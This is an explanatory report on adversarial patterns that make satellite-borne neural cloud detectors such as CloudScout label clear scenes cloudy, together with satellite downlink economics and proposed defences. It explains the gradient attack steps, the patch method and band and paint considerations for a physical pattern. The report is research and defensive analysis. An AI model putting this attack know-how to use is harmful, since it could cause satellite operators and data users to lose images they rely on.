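# Adversarial patterns against neural cloud detectors on Earth observation satellites, and the defences proposed

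## What is a cloud detector, and what does it mean to fool one?

Some Earth observation satellites carry a cloud detector, a program that labels each image cloudy or clear, and send only the clear images to the ground. In *Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector*, Du, Law and colleagues (2021) simulated placing a pattern of paint colours in clear scenes, which made such a detector label most of those scenes cloudy. A satellite acting on that label would discard the clear image.

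For that experiment, Du and colleagues trained their own network, called the replica detector below, to the published design of CloudScout. CloudScout is a small neural network that the University of Pisa and partners designed for the European Space Agency (ESA) satellite PhiSat-1. The researchers added the pattern digitally to images from another ESA mission, Sentinel-2, and did not paint it on any real object.

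### What the satellite records

An ordinary camera records red, green and blue light, while a multispectral sensor records more ranges of wavelength, including some invisible to people. Each range, called a spectral band, yields one image layer, and the layers from one capture are stacked into a data cube. Each cube that Du and colleagues used has 512 by 512 pixels in 13 bands, about 3.4 million numbers in total, and covers a square of ground roughly 10 km on a side.

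The first Sentinel-2 satellite, Sentinel-2A, has been in orbit since 2015, and ESA launched the third, Sentinel-2C, in September 2024. ESA gives the following values for Sentinel-2A's sensor.

| Band | Name | Central wavelength (nm) | Width (nm) | Native resolution (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coastal aerosol | 442.7 | 20 | 60 |
| 2 | Blue | 492.7 | 65 | 10 |
| 3 | Green | 559.8 | 35 | 10 |
| 4 | Red | 664.6 | 30 | 10 |
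| 5 | Vegetation red edge | 704.1 | 14 | 20 |
| 6 | Vegetation red edge | 740.5 | 14 | 20 |
| 7 | Vegetation red edge | 782.8 | 19 | 20 |
| 8 | Near infrared | 832.8 | 105 | 10 |
| 8A | Narrow near infrared | 864.7 | 21 | 20 |
| 9 | Water vapour | 945.1 | 19 | 60 |
| 10 | Cirrus | 1373.5 | 29 | 60 |
| 11 | Short-wave infrared | 1613.7 | 90 | 20 |
| 12 | Short-wave infrared | 2202.4 | 174 | 20 |

Humans see light from roughly 400 to 700 nm, so nine of the thirteen bands lie outside the visible range. The replica detector uses only bands 1, 2 and 8. Resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers, differs between bands, so combining them into a single cube requires resampling them to a common grid. Du and colleagues used a 20 m grid, so their cubes hold a band 1 value every 20 m but no detail finer than the 60 m pixels in which the sensor recorded that band.

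The numbers in the cube are top-of-atmosphere reflectances. Raw brightness would depend on the season and the time of day, so ESA divides it by the sunlight available. Rearranged, the conversion in ESA's *Sentinel-2 MSI User Guide* reads:

reflectance = π × L / (E × U × cos θ)

L is the radiance, the light that reaches the sensor from a given direction. E is the solar irradiance in that band, U corrects for the changing distance between Earth and Sun, and θ is the angle of the Sun from the vertical. When the Sun is 60 degrees from the vertical, cos θ is 0.5, so the ground receives half as much light per square metre as it would with the Sun overhead, and the formula doubles the result to compensate. According to ESA's *Level-1C Algorithm*, the values often fall between 0 and 1. "Top of atmosphere" means the figure still includes light that air and airborne particles scattered towards the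 sensor, as well as light the ground reflected.

### Rules, learned detectors, masks and labels

The older way to find clouds is to write rules. Clouds are bright, so the rules pick out bright pixels and then exclude those that are probably something else. ESA's scene classification for Sentinel-2 starts with red light, band 4. A pixel with a reflectance below 0.07 counts as clear and one above 0.25 as provisionally cloudy. Between those values, the cloud probability rises linearly from 0 to 1. Snow is about as bright as cloud in green light but absorbs short-wave infrared, which clouds reflect, so comparing bands 3 and 11 separates the two. Desert sand and rock tend to reflect more in band 11 than in band 8, while clouds do the opposite. Band 10 is used to detect thin cirrus. Water vapour low in the atmosphere absorbs light at that wavelength, so a signal there usually comes from something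 high up.

Anyone can read such rules and trace why a pixel failed, but the rules also produce errors without any attacker. ESA warns that the simpler mask supplied with Sentinel-2's reflectance images can label surfaces that reflect strongly in blue as cloud. *CloudMamba* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that hand-set thresholds are also sensitive to the sensor, the land cover and the imaging conditions. Researchers first responded by designing features by hand, such as measures of texture, and using a statistical classifier to weigh them. Most now use deep neural networks, which learn the features from labelled examples.

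Whatever its method, a detector produces either a pixel-level mask, which marks every pixel as cloudy or clear, or a scene-level label, which classifies the whole image. A mask can be converted into a label by comparing the share of cloudy pixels with a threshold. For PhiSat-1 that threshold was 70%, and *CloudScout* (Giuffrida, Diana and colleagues, 2020) describes a satellite that transmits images with less cloud than that. Its network, however, labels the image directly, without producing a mask.

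This shortcut affects how much a small pattern can achieve. A 512 by 512 image has 262,144 pixels, and the pattern in the main experiments covers 100 by 100 of them, just under 4%. If a detector made a mask and then counted the cloudy pixels, a pattern that misled it only about the covered pixels could raise the cloud share by less than four percentage points. A scene-level network has no such limit, because any part of the image can shift its single output. Mask-making networks also use each pixel's surroundings, so a pattern might cause errors in nearby pixels too, but Du and colleagues attacked only scene-level networks.

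They regarded the usual mask-making networks as too heavy for a satellite, but that judgement is now out of date. Du, Del Prete and colleagues (2025), in *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model*, compressed a large general-purpose network for satellite images and gave it two alternative output stages, one producing a label for each image tile and the other a mask. On a ground copy of HyperScout-2, the type of imager that PhiSat-1 carries, the label took 5.35 seconds per tile and the mask 5.49. Either way, a full image cube of 88 tiles still took more than nine minutes. The team also ran the network aboard the International Space Station, using uploaded test images because a power fault had disabled the camera.

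The same work shows that a learned detector can fail even when nobody is attacking it. The researchers trained the tile classifier on Sentinel-2 images, and its accuracy was 39.77% on images from Kanyini, an Australian satellite whose pixels cover 75 m. Retraining the classifier's final part on labelled Kanyini images raised accuracy to 97.22%. Du, Del Prete and colleagues list resilience to digital and physical perturbations among the open problems.

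Current research on cloud detection concentrates on clouds that are hard to detect, such as thin cloud. The ground shows through thin cloud, so its spectrum overlaps with that of the surface. Yang and colleagues use one network to draw a mask and estimate its own uncertainty, then pass the uncertain regions to a second network. In *Weakly Supervised Cloud Detection Combining Spectral Features and Multi-Scale Deep Network*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) combine scene-level labels for small windows with an estimate of cloud thickness to obtain a mask. They compute the initial estimate from the blue and green bands, because thin cloud affects blue most. They also report that scene-level networks often label the clear gaps between scattered clouds as cloudy.

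### From an image to a probability

The replica detector is a convolutional network. Its basic operation is the filter, a small grid of numbers that the program slides across the image. At each position the program multiplies every number in the grid by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. One filter may give a large sum at the edge of a bright area, another over a smooth white surface. The sums form a new layer, in which the program typically sets negative values to zero, and further filters then work on that layer. The program also shrinks the layers as it goes, so later filters respond to larger shapes. Finally, fully connected layers weigh all the remaining values together and reduce them to a single score, z. A standard function turns the score into a probability of cloud:

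p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of −2.9 gives about 0.05, and a score of 2.9 gives about 0.95. Du and colleagues count an image as cloudy when the probability exceeds 0.5.

Training sets the network's weights, which are the numbers in its filters and final layers. The program runs a labelled image through the network and computes a loss, which measures how wrong the answer is. For a cloudy image the usual loss is −log p, which is near zero when p is near 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. For a clear image it is −log(1 − p). The program then uses calculus to find the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. It adjusts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats this for many images.

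### Running the search on the image

An attacker can use the same calculation and hold the weights fixed while the pixels vary. The gradient then gives, for every pixel in every band, the direction in which a small change would push the answer. Ghamisi, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI for Earth Observation*, describe the relation compactly: training minimises the loss, and an attack looks for a change to the input that maximises it. One common step is:

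new image = old image + ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to the image)

Here ε is a small step size and "sign" keeps only the direction of each change, up or down. The attacker recomputes the gradient at the new image and takes another step, repeating this until the label flips or the changes reach a limit set in advance. The formula raises the loss for the correct label. The attacker can instead lower the loss for a chosen wrong label, as Du and colleagues did when they lowered −log p on clear scenes, which raises the cloud probability.

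A toy calculation shows why small changes can be enough to fool a detector. Suppose a detector multiplied each input by a weight and added the results. A 512 by 512 image in three bands has 786,432 inputs. Let the weights have an average size of 0.01, and let the score start at −2.9, which corresponds to a cloud probability of 0.05. If the attacker changes every reflectance value by 0.001 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 786,432 × 0.01 × 0.001, or about 7.9. This brings the score to about 5 and the probability to about 0.99. A real network is not linear, so the attacker takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each.

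An adversarial example is an input crafted in this way to produce a wrong answer. The toy attack spreads a faint change over the whole image, whereas an adversarial patch confines the change to one region, where it can be as strong as the attacker likes. The attacker can also optimise one patch over many images and positions, so that it works in scenes that weren't used in the search. Du and colleagues built on this method and call the result an "adversarial cube" because it has a value in each of the 13 bands. This report uses the term "adversarial pattern".

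### What the attacker knows and can touch

An attacker needs the network's weights to follow the gradient exactly. In a white-box attack, the attacker has both the weights and the network's architecture. *Defense against Adversarial Cloud Attack on Remote Sensing Salient Object Detection* (Sun, Fu and colleagues, 2023) defines a black-box attack as one in which the attacker has little knowledge of the target. Du and colleagues assumed a white-box attack, arguing that CloudScout's designers had published detailed information on the model and its training data, and that a defender should plan for the worst case anyway. However, knowing the published design is not the same as having the weights aboard the satellite, and the experiment gave the attacker the exact weights of the replica.

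A digital attack alters the image data, for example in a memory buffer. Sun and colleagues mention tampering while the image is in transit between the sensor and the computer that analyses it. If a satellite filters its own images, interfering with the downlink (the radio link to the ground) would be too late, because the detector has already run. A digital attacker would have to get into the satellite's computer, and someone with that access might simply delete the images. A physical attack changes the scene being photographed, so it needs access only to the ground. Du and colleagues designed their pattern for a physical attack, basing its colours on measurements of real exterior paints, but they evaluated it digitally.

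A false negative labels a cloudy scene clear and wastes downlink capacity on a poor image, while a false positive labels a clear scene cloudy and loses the image. The requirements for *CloudScout* therefore capped false positives at 1.2%, "to avoid the loss of potentially good images". Ordinary test images can show whether a network meets that cap, but they give no bound on its errors when a scene contains an adversarial pattern designed to cause false positives.

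Another family of attacks, with a confusingly similar name, uses false clouds to fool networks that do something other than detect clouds. In the "adversarial cloud" of Sun and colleagues, the attacker adds computed, natural-looking haze to an image so that a network fails to pick out the salient objects in it, such as ships or buildings. *Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2024) uses a cloud-like disguise against networks that classify images. When the target is a cloud detector, the attacker wants a false "cloudy" result, and the pattern that produces it need not look like a cloud to a person.

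## Why do satellites drop cloudy images before sending data down?

Satellites drop cloudy images because their cameras collect more data than their radios can send. A satellite in low orbit is out of range of its ground stations most of the time, so it stores its images and transmits them when a station comes into view. Sandford, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Global cloud property models for real-time triage on board visible–shortwave infrared spectrometers*, call storage and downlink volume the most important bottleneck on what such a mission delivers. Images of cloud tops are little use for mapping crops or minerals, so they are an obvious choice to leave out.

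### The downlink budget

Three numbers determine how much a satellite can deliver:

data per day = passes per day × usable seconds per pass × bits per second

The satellite's orbit and the ground station's location determine how many passes there are and how long each one lasts. Furutanpey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clear-Weighted Bit Allocation for Satellite Downlinks*, simulated one day of a Sentinel-2 satellite's orbit over a station on Svalbard and obtained 15 passes. Svalbard gets many passes because satellites in near-polar orbits come within range on almost every circuit, whereas a station near the equator sees far fewer. A satellite at 510 km, the altitude of ESA's Φsat-2, stays more than 5 degrees above the horizon for about nine minutes when it flies straight overhead, and for less time on other passes. Even 15 overhead passes would therefore give little more than two hours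 of contact a day.

The bit rate depends largely on transmitter power and antenna size, both of which are limited on small satellites. Φsat-2 measures 22 by 10 by 33 cm. According to eoPortal's *PhiSat-1 & -2 Nanosatellite Mission*, it sends its images through an array of flat patch antennas, and its batteries store about 46 watt-hours, roughly as much as a laptop's. *Adaptive and Robust Image Processing on CubeSats* (2025) notes that renting more ground stations raises capacity only linearly and undermines the low cost that is the reason for building small satellites.

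Sensors have improved faster than radios. Gianluca Furano, who led work on data systems and onboard computing at ESA, said in eeNews Europe's *First satellite with AI on board uses Intel chip* that sensor output grows by a factor of 100 per generation and downlink capacity by a factor of three to five. If those figures hold, the share of its data that a satellite can send down shrinks by a factor of 20 to 33 with each generation. *Towards Autonomous Aircraft Surveillance from Nanosatellites through On-Board Inference* (2026) also describes satellites as capturing far more data than they can send down, and proposes sending a few kilobytes of aircraft coordinates instead of the images.

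CHIME, a planned ESA mission that will record land and coasts in more than 200 bands, shows how much data a satellite can produce. In *CHIME Onboard Processing*, Camarero, Vitulli and colleagues (2022) put the instrument's raw output at over 4 gigabits per second and over 100 terabits per day. They expected compression to shrink this at least fourfold while keeping errors below the sensor's own noise, which would still leave up to about 25 terabits a day. Sending that much in 15 nine-minute passes would require the radio to transmit at about 3 gigabits per second throughout.

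### How much can a filter save?

Clouds cover about two thirds of the Earth's surface at any moment, but the share of images a satellite can drop depends on how the clouds are distributed among them. Suppose a filter drops images with at least 70% cloud. If clouds covered 66% of every image, it would drop none. If two thirds of the images were completely overcast and the rest cloudless, it would drop two thirds of them, even though the average cloud cover would be practically the same.

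The amount of cloud in a satellite's images also depends on where it takes them. Sandford and colleagues put annual cloud cover at 68–72% over the oceans and 54–58% over land, and many missions photograph mainly land. A mission that concentrates on deserts will have even less cloud in its images.

While PhiSat-1 was still in its commissioning phase, its team forecast that filtering would save about 30% of bandwidth, according to TNW's *Inside the world's first AI-powered satellite* (2020). Other forecasts are higher. *Adaptive and Robust Image Processing on CubeSats* cites a reduction of up to about 67% in the number of images sent, and Sandford and colleagues expected screening to roughly double the usable data per downlink.

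These figures are easier to compare as increases in the number of useful images sent. If a filter removes a share s of the images, all of them useless, and other captures are waiting to take their place, the satellite can send 1 / (1 − s) times as many useful images. A 30% saving means 1.43 times as many, 50% means twice as many, and 67% means three times as many.

EMIT, a NASA instrument that has mapped minerals from the International Space Station since 2022, has screened out cloudy data in flight. *EMIT’s Onboard Data Analysis* (Thompson, Green and colleagues, 2022) charts the useful data per transmitted byte during EMIT's first weeks, on a scale from 100% to 140% of the yield without screening. A yield of 140% corresponds to dropping about 29% of the data. EMIT therefore fell well short of doubling its yield, probably in part because it mainly targeted arid regions with relatively few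 clouds.

### PhiSat-1 and Φsat-2

PhiSat-1 went into orbit in September 2020 as one of a pair of small satellites for monitoring polar ice and soil moisture. It carried the Myriad 2, a commercial Intel chip not designed for space. Before launch, the chip passed 36 hours of radiation testing at CERN without modification. On this chip, the CloudScout detector took 325 milliseconds at 1.8 watts to make one decision, so it used very little energy, about 0.6 joules each time.

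At first, PhiSat-1 saved every image and recorded the network's decision, so that people on the ground could compare the two. ESA's *Cloud mask from F sat 1* (2020) then announced that the satellite had "successfully enabled the pre-filtering" of its data, so that only usable parts of images went to the ground. The mission showed that a neural network could run on an accelerator chip in orbit and sort real images by cloud cover. The 92% accuracy in *CloudScout*, however, comes from Sentinel-2 images that the team had converted to resemble those of the new camera.

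There is also some doubt about which version of the network flew. The *CloudScout* article describes a scene-level network and leaves one that marks individual pixels for future work. But *The Φ-Sat-1 mission* (Giuffrida, Fanucci and Meoni, 2021) refers to a CloudScout "segmentation" network, meaning one that produces a mask, and ESA's announcement came with a map of cloud probabilities within an image tile. The network in orbit therefore seems to have differed from the published scene-level design that Du and colleagues copied for their attack.

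ESA launched the successor, Φsat-2, in August 2024. Its camera records seven bands from visible light to near infrared, plus a panchromatic band that combines a broad range of wavelengths. Each pixel covers about 5 m of ground. The satellite runs six applications, including ship detection, wildfire detection and a cloud detector from the company KP Labs. ESA's *New satellite demonstrates the power of AI for Earth observation* (2024) stated that Φsat-2 would send only clear, usable images to Earth.

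According to ESA's *Φsat-2 begins science phase for AI Earth images* (2025), the Φsat-2 team originally planned to send down only the results of the onboard applications, known as Level 2 data. During the nine months of commissioning, it decided to offer Level 1 data too, the calibrated images themselves, because developers need them to build and train new applications. About 3,000 images were openly available by March 2026, according to *The ESA Φsat-2 mission* (Albani, Melega and Longepe, 2026). ESA was then planning to extend the mission by a year.

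### Deleting, ranking and compressing

ESA has described the cloud application on Φsat-2 in two ways. The July 2025 article mentions "discarding images obscured by cloud cover", whereas Albani and colleagues describe a tool for prioritising what to downlink and for supplying cloud information to the other applications. Their later description fits better with the decision to publish Level 1 images. Prioritising images would also limit what an attacker could achieve, because a wrong "cloudy" label would move an image down the queue without erasing it.

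EMIT, by contrast, clearly deletes data. Its program compares each pixel with brightness thresholds in three bands, adjusted for the height of the Sun, and counts the pixel as cloudy if it exceeds all three. If more than 25% of a segment is cloudy, the program cuts the segment out. According to NASA's user-support account, Earthdata - wxedward (2025), in *LP DAAC FAQ*, these gaps appear as black rectangles and no information from them reaches the ground. But EMIT's filter is a fixed rule, not a neural network, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. A pattern covering 4% of a segment could not reach the 25% limit by itself, even if all its pixels counted as cloudy.

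The CHIME team considered deleting cloudy pixels but listed the loss of potentially useful data as a drawback. It kept them and compressed them more heavily, which reduced the data by 20–35% in test images with around 40% cloud. Furutanpey and colleagues similarly trained a neural compressor to use fewer bytes on clouds. At equal quality on clear ground, it needed 39% fewer bytes than the same network trained without that objective, and it discarded no frames. If such methods work in orbit, there is less reason to delete whole images.

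Other missions use onboard computing mainly to extract information. Du, Del Prete and colleagues list CogniSAT-6, which has run more than 20 applications, such as flood detection and volcano monitoring. Italy's HEO satellites, part of the national IRIDE programme, are designed to send maps of burnt land or selected regions where possible, while still letting analysts work from raw data on the ground. Thind, Mwangi and colleagues (2026) describe this design in *Assessing the Added Value of Onboard Earth Observation Processing* and report that the onboard burnt-area model is still being added to the service. They also note that Europe's main operational services still download full scenes before analysing them, and that most AI in orbit remains experimental.

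PhiSat-1 is the clearest example among these missions of a neural cloud detector that could discard images, and eoPortal lists the mission as complete. Few satellites now in orbit are publicly known to use the design that Du and colleagues attacked in simulation, though more missions could adopt it. Commercial operators may run similar filters without publishing the details.

### A thousand captures

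Scaled to 1,000 captures, the error figures in *CloudScout* give the following counts for such a filter. "Too cloudy" means at least 70% cloud.

| | Too cloudy | Clear enough | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled cloudy and deleted | 325 | 10 | 335 |
| Labelled clear and sent | 68 | 597 | 665 |
| Total | 393 | 607 | 1,000 |

The satellite sends 665 of the 1,000 images. If all images are the same size, it saves 33.5% of its bandwidth, compared with 39.3% for a perfect detector. It wrongly drops 10 of the 607 clear images, a false positive rate of 1.6%, and sends 68 of the 393 cloudy ones, a false negative rate of 17%. *CloudScout* reports its false positives as 1% because it divides by all 1,000 images. The saving is close to the PhiSat-1 team's estimate of 30%, but it depends on the mix of clear and cloudy images in the test data, which could differ on a real mission.

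Suppose someone places an adversarial pattern at one site. Φsat-2 takes about 12 images a day, so 1,000 captures take about 83 days. Its planned orbit gives access to any place every 15 days on average, so it could photograph the site five or six times in that period. With the mix in the table, about three of those images would be clear. If the pattern makes the detector reject all three, a user who needs that site loses every clear image of it for almost three months. But the mission's false positives rise only from 10 to 13, and its accuracy falls only from 92.2% to 91.9%. Chance could easily produce this change, since a count that averages 10 typically varies by about 3.

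Errors also cluster by place without any attack. The CHIME team's preferred detector wrongly flagged an average of 0.60% of pixels across 42 test images, but 10.7% in one image of a desert unlike anything in its training data. CloudScout's two false positives on a set of 24 difficult images both showed ice, one at the Aral Sea and the other at Lake Erie.

An operator could find such a cluster by checking each site's rejected images, but not if the satellite has deleted them. *Orbit-AWARE* (Geng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for filters that become unreliable as conditions change. Aggregate accuracy can hide the losses, and the discarded images may be the evidence that would have exposed the fault. An attack could go unnoticed in the same way, unless the satellite keeps some images regardless of their label.

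### What each error costs

In the example, the detector misses 68 cloudy images, and these false negatives make up about 10% of everything the satellite sends. People on the ground can recognise and delete them, and use them to retrain the detector. False negatives do more harm when the downlink is full, because a useless image can then delay a good one or push it out of storage.

When the detector mistakes a clear image for a cloudy one (a false positive), an operator can still request the image later if the satellite stores rejected images. If the satellite deletes them, a later pass may replace a lost picture of a mine or a harbour, but not one of a flood that has since receded or a ship that has left.

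Deleting a correctly labelled cloudy image still loses some clear ground, because even an image with 80% cloud shows some. If the 325 correctly rejected images in the example were 95% cloudy on average, they would together contain as much clear ground as 16 cloudless images, more than the 10 that the detector loses by mistake. Furutanpey and colleagues measured both kinds of loss by applying CloudScout's 70% rule to the output of their own detector. On one set of Sentinel-2 images, the rule deleted 5.4% of all clear pixels, 3.1 points through false positives and 2.3 points through correctly rejected images. On a second set, labelled by experts and not used to train the detector, the loss was 21%, mostly through false positives. The 1% in *CloudScout* may therefore be a poor guide to results with other detectors and images.

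Designers can make a detector more reluctant to reject images. Suppose a false positive costs α times as much as a false negative, and the detector's probability of cloud, p, is accurate. Rejecting the image then has an expected cost of α × (1 − p), and sending it has an expected cost of p. Rejection is the better choice only when

p > α / (α + 1)

If false positives and false negatives are penalised equally, the cut-off is 0.5. The CloudScout team doubled the training penalty for false positives, which has roughly the same effect as raising the cut-off to 0.67. Sandford and colleagues tried penalties of 10, 100 and 1,000 when developing thresholds for missions such as EMIT. These penalties correspond to cut-offs of about 0.91, 0.99 and 0.999.

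A higher cut-off also makes an attacker's task harder, though not necessarily by much. The attacker has to raise the network's score z above 0 to pass a cut-off of 0.5, and above about 4.6 to pass one of 0.99. The toy attack in the previous section changed each reflectance value by only 0.001 and raised z to about 5.

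## How does the attacked detector decide, and which bands does it read?

CloudScout is a fairly small network. It takes a 512 by 512 pixel image in three bands, slides filters over it, keeps only the strongest response to each filter, and turns those responses into one probability of cloud, which an attacker has to raise. The replica detector works the same way and reads the same bands: 1 (coastal aerosol), 2 (blue) and 8 (near infrared). Snow and white paint look much like cloud in all three.

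### From 786,432 numbers to one

*An FPGA-Based Hardware Accelerator for CNNs Inference on Board Satellites* (2021), a follow-up from the University of Pisa and ESA, describes CloudScout as having ten convolutional layers. The first layer uses filters of 5 by 5 pixels. Three groups of three layers follow, each with filters of 3 by 3, then 1 by 1, then 3 by 3 pixels. A 1 by 1 filter combines the previous layer's outputs at a single position. Two successive 3 by 3 filters cover the same area as one 5 by 5 filter but need fewer weights. After the first layer and after each group, max pooling replaces every block of 2 by 2 values with the largest of the four. These four rounds of pooling shrink each grid of values from 512 by 512 to about 32 by 32.

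*Domain Adaptation for Satellite-Borne Hyperspectral Cloud Detection* (Du, Doan and colleagues, 2023) gives weight counts for a network built to this design, and some layer sizes can be worked out from them. Going from three input bands to eight added 16,000 weights, or 3,200 per band, which is the number needed for 128 filters of 5 by 5 pixels. The two fully connected layers at the end have 263,682 weights, which exactly fits 512 inputs, 512 intermediate values and 2 outputs (512 × 512 + 512 + 512 × 2 + 2).

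Before the final layers, the network reduces the image to 512 numbers by global max pooling. For each of the last 512 filters, it keeps only the largest response in a 32 by 32 grid. The designers chose this step to save memory. If all 524,288 responses went into the first fully connected layer, that layer alone would need 268 million weights.

Global max pooling also helps explain how a small pattern could change the label of a whole scene. Suppose that in a clear scene a filter gives 10 at two grid positions that fall on the pattern and 0 everywhere else. The average over the grid would be 0.02, but the maximum would be 10, the same as if the whole scene had produced that response. If the filters move one pixel at a time, as is usual, each grid position draws on a window 76 pixels wide. That window fits inside the 100 by 100 pattern, so some responses can come from the pattern alone.

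An adversarial pattern can raise a maximum response but cannot lower one that comes from fields or roads elsewhere in the scene. If the final layers treat such responses as evidence of clear ground, the pattern has to outweigh them.

The final layers produce two scores, one for "cloudy" and one for "clear". The score z introduced earlier is the cloudy score minus the clear score, so an attacker can change z by changing either one.

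### Two thresholds and a lopsided penalty

The designers wanted the network to label an image cloudy when clouds covered at least 70% of it. Most of their images were either almost fully overcast or almost cloudless, so they had few examples near that threshold and trained in two stages to compensate.

In the first stage, the *CloudScout* team labelled every image with at least 30% cloud as cloudy and trained the whole network, so that the filters would learn what the team called the "cloud shape". In the second stage, they relabelled the images using a 70% threshold, froze the filters and adjusted only the fully connected layers. An image with 50% cloud thus counted as cloudy in the first stage and clear in the second. In the replica, the fully connected layers hold about a fifth of the weights, and those weights have to learn the 70% threshold.

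Both stages used a loss that doubles the penalty for calling a clear image cloudy:

loss = −y × log p − 2 × (1 − y) × log(1 − p)

Here y is 1 for a cloudy image and 0 for a clear one, and p is the network's probability of cloud. If the network gives a cloudy image a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3. If it gives a clear image a probability of 0.9, which is just as wrong, the loss is 4.6.

This changes what the output means. Take a group of images that look alike to the network, of which a share q is really cloudy. The output with the lowest average loss is not q but

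p = q / (2 − q)

If half of the images are cloudy, the best output is 0.33, and the network labels them all clear. The output reaches 0.5 only when two thirds of them are cloudy, so the doubled penalty acts like the cut-off of 0.67 mentioned earlier. An attacker who wants a false positive has to overcome this bias, but it shifts z by only log 2, or about 0.7.

The team also reported using a measure called the F2 score, on the grounds that it gives more weight to false positives. But their printed formula multiplies false negatives by four and leaves false positives as they are, so the low number of false positives is probably due to the loss.

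### What the mission required and what the network achieved

ESA's mission had three main requirements. The network had to fit into 5 MB, so that operators could upload a new version over the low-bandwidth radio link. It had to be at least 85% accurate, even in difficult cases such as clouds over ice or salt lakes. False positives could make up at most 1.2% of all images.

CloudScout met all three on a board with the Myriad 2 chip. It took up 2.1 MB and reached 92% accuracy with 1.03% false positives, at the 325 milliseconds and 1.8 watts already mentioned. The evidence for the false positive figure is weaker than it looks, because the abstract of *CloudScout* gives it as a test-set result but the results section attributes it to all 43,092 images (21,546 originals and a noisy copy of each). The team had trained the final layers on 62% of those images. The accuracy is better supported, as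 *An FPGA-Based Hardware Accelerator for CNNs Inference on Board Satellites* gives 92.3% on 10,766 test images. But this figure measures agreement with another program, because the Slovenian company Sinergise had labelled the images with its own cloud-detection algorithm.

The network performed much worse on the 24 images that the team picked for their difficulty. It labelled 16 correctly and missed six of the eight cloudy ones. It assigned a cloud probability of 0% to an Algerian scene with 98% cloud, and 99% to a scene of the Aral Sea with 35% cloud. One of the missed images showed fog over Bonneville, and the team attributed the error to the lack of fog in the training data.

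None of the 24 probabilities fell between 18% and 96%. Even the wrong predictions had extreme probabilities, so an operator could not have caught them by setting aside uncertain cases. The errors are also consistent with a network that keeps maximum values and has no direct way to count cloudy pixels. The team attributed one error, on an image of Lake Erie with 65% cloud, to the fixed threshold, and suggested using a network that produces cloud masks for such borderline images.

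### Why it reads three bands

Intel's development kit, which converts a trained network into a form that the Myriad 2 can run, accepted images with at most three bands because it relied on a data format designed for ordinary pictures. Sinergise therefore used principal component analysis to choose three of Sentinel-2's thirteen bands, and selected bands 1, 2 and 8. This method finds the weighted combinations of bands that vary most from pixel to pixel. Bands that contribute heavily to those combinations carry much of the information in the image.

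Principal component analysis doesn't use labels, so it cannot tell variation caused by clouds from variation caused by forests and lakes. Clouds are bright in the three bands that Du and colleagues call "cloud-sensitive", but a different three might be better for telling clouds from other bright things.

PhiSat-1's camera, HyperScout-2, also limited which bands the detector could read. eoPortal lists visible, near-infrared and thermal infrared channels for it, but no short-wave infrared. The *CloudScout* team counted ten of Sentinel-2's 13 bands with a match on the camera, so the three without one are presumably bands 10, 11 and 12. A better compiler would not have made those bands available.

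### Clouds, snow, sand and roofs

Cloud droplets are typically about ten times larger than the wavelengths in bands 1, 2 and 8, so they scatter all three bands about equally. Liquid water also absorbs very little of this light. A thick cloud is therefore bright and nearly white in all three bands the detector reads.

Most land is not bright in both band 1 and band 8. Leaves absorb blue light and strongly reflect near infrared, while open water is dark in band 8. Air also scatters sunlight into the sensor in proportion to 1 / wavelength⁴, so it scatters about 12 times as much in band 1 as in band 8. A hazy scene can therefore look fairly bright in band 1 without any cloud, and comparing it with band 8 helps to correct for that.

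The table gives the usual appearance of each surface from orbit. Real surfaces vary, and band 10 assumes reasonably humid air.

| | Bands 1 and 2 | Band 8 | Band 10 (cirrus) | Bands 11 and 12 (short-wave infrared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thick low cloud | Bright | Bright | Dark or faint | Bright |
| Thin high cirrus | Faint | Faint | Visible | Faint |
| Fresh snow | Bright | Bright | Dark | Dark |
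| Desert sand | Fairly dark | Bright | Dark | Bright |
| White-painted roof | Bright | Bright | Dark | Medium to bright |
| Vegetation | Dark | Bright | Dark | Medium to dark |

Sand is the easiest bright surface for a three-band detector to distinguish from cloud. Iron minerals in most sand absorb blue light, so it is clearly brighter in band 8 than in bands 1 and 2. Salt flats are harder to distinguish because they lack this colour.

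Snow has almost the same colours as cloud in the three bands, so the network has to rely on texture and shape. This can work. Among the 24 difficult images, the network gave a snowy Alpine scene with 9% cloud a 0% probability of being cloudy, and an almost cloudless scene of Greenland a probability of 18%. But in the Aral Sea image, it apparently treated the ice as a continuation of the cloud.

Bands 11 and 12 would remove most of this confusion. Snow is dark in them because its grains are much larger than cloud particles, so light passes through more ice before it escapes. The contrast is weaker for high clouds, which consist of ice crystals.

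White roofs are the closest everyday equivalent of a painted pattern. The usual white pigment, titanium dioxide, reflects bands 1, 2 and 8 about equally. Many white paints also reflect a fair amount of short-wave infrared, so a detector that read bands 11 and 12 would limit which paints an attacker could use but would not rule the attack out.

Water vapour absorbs light in band 10, so no paint can make a surface look bright there, except perhaps on high, dry terrain. However, the same vapour hides low clouds, so a detector cannot conclude from a dark band 10 that the sky is clear. It has to use band 10 together with other bands, which was possible for the 13-band detector that Du and colleagues tested as a defence.

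The *CloudScout* team suggested using thermal infrared to help tell clouds from ice, because it shows the outlines of clouds well. PhiSat-1's camera had thermal channels, but their pixels were 390 m wide, compared with 75 m for the visible and near-infrared channels.

### Which of the three bands can people see?

Du and colleagues define the visible bands as 2, 3 and 4, the blue, green and red of an ordinary colour image. Of these, the detector reads only band 2. An attacker could therefore change how a surface appears in bands 1 and 8 without changing how it looks in a colour satellite picture.

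The definition works for an analyst at a screen but not for somebody standing next to the pattern, because only band 8 is invisible to the eye. Band 1 covers roughly 433 to 453 nm, which is violet-blue light, and the eye's blue-sensitive cells respond most strongly at about those wavelengths.

Band 1 also gives an attacker less room for changes that don't show in the colour image than the definition implies. Its upper edge lies less than 10 nm from the lower edge of band 2, and the reflectance of most paints changes little over such a short interval. A paint that is bright in band 1 will therefore usually be bright in band 2, which is part of the colour image. Band 8 is far enough from the visible bands to vary independently. Two black paints can look identical and still differ greatly in near infrared, because some black pigments absorb it and others reflect it.

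### The replica detector

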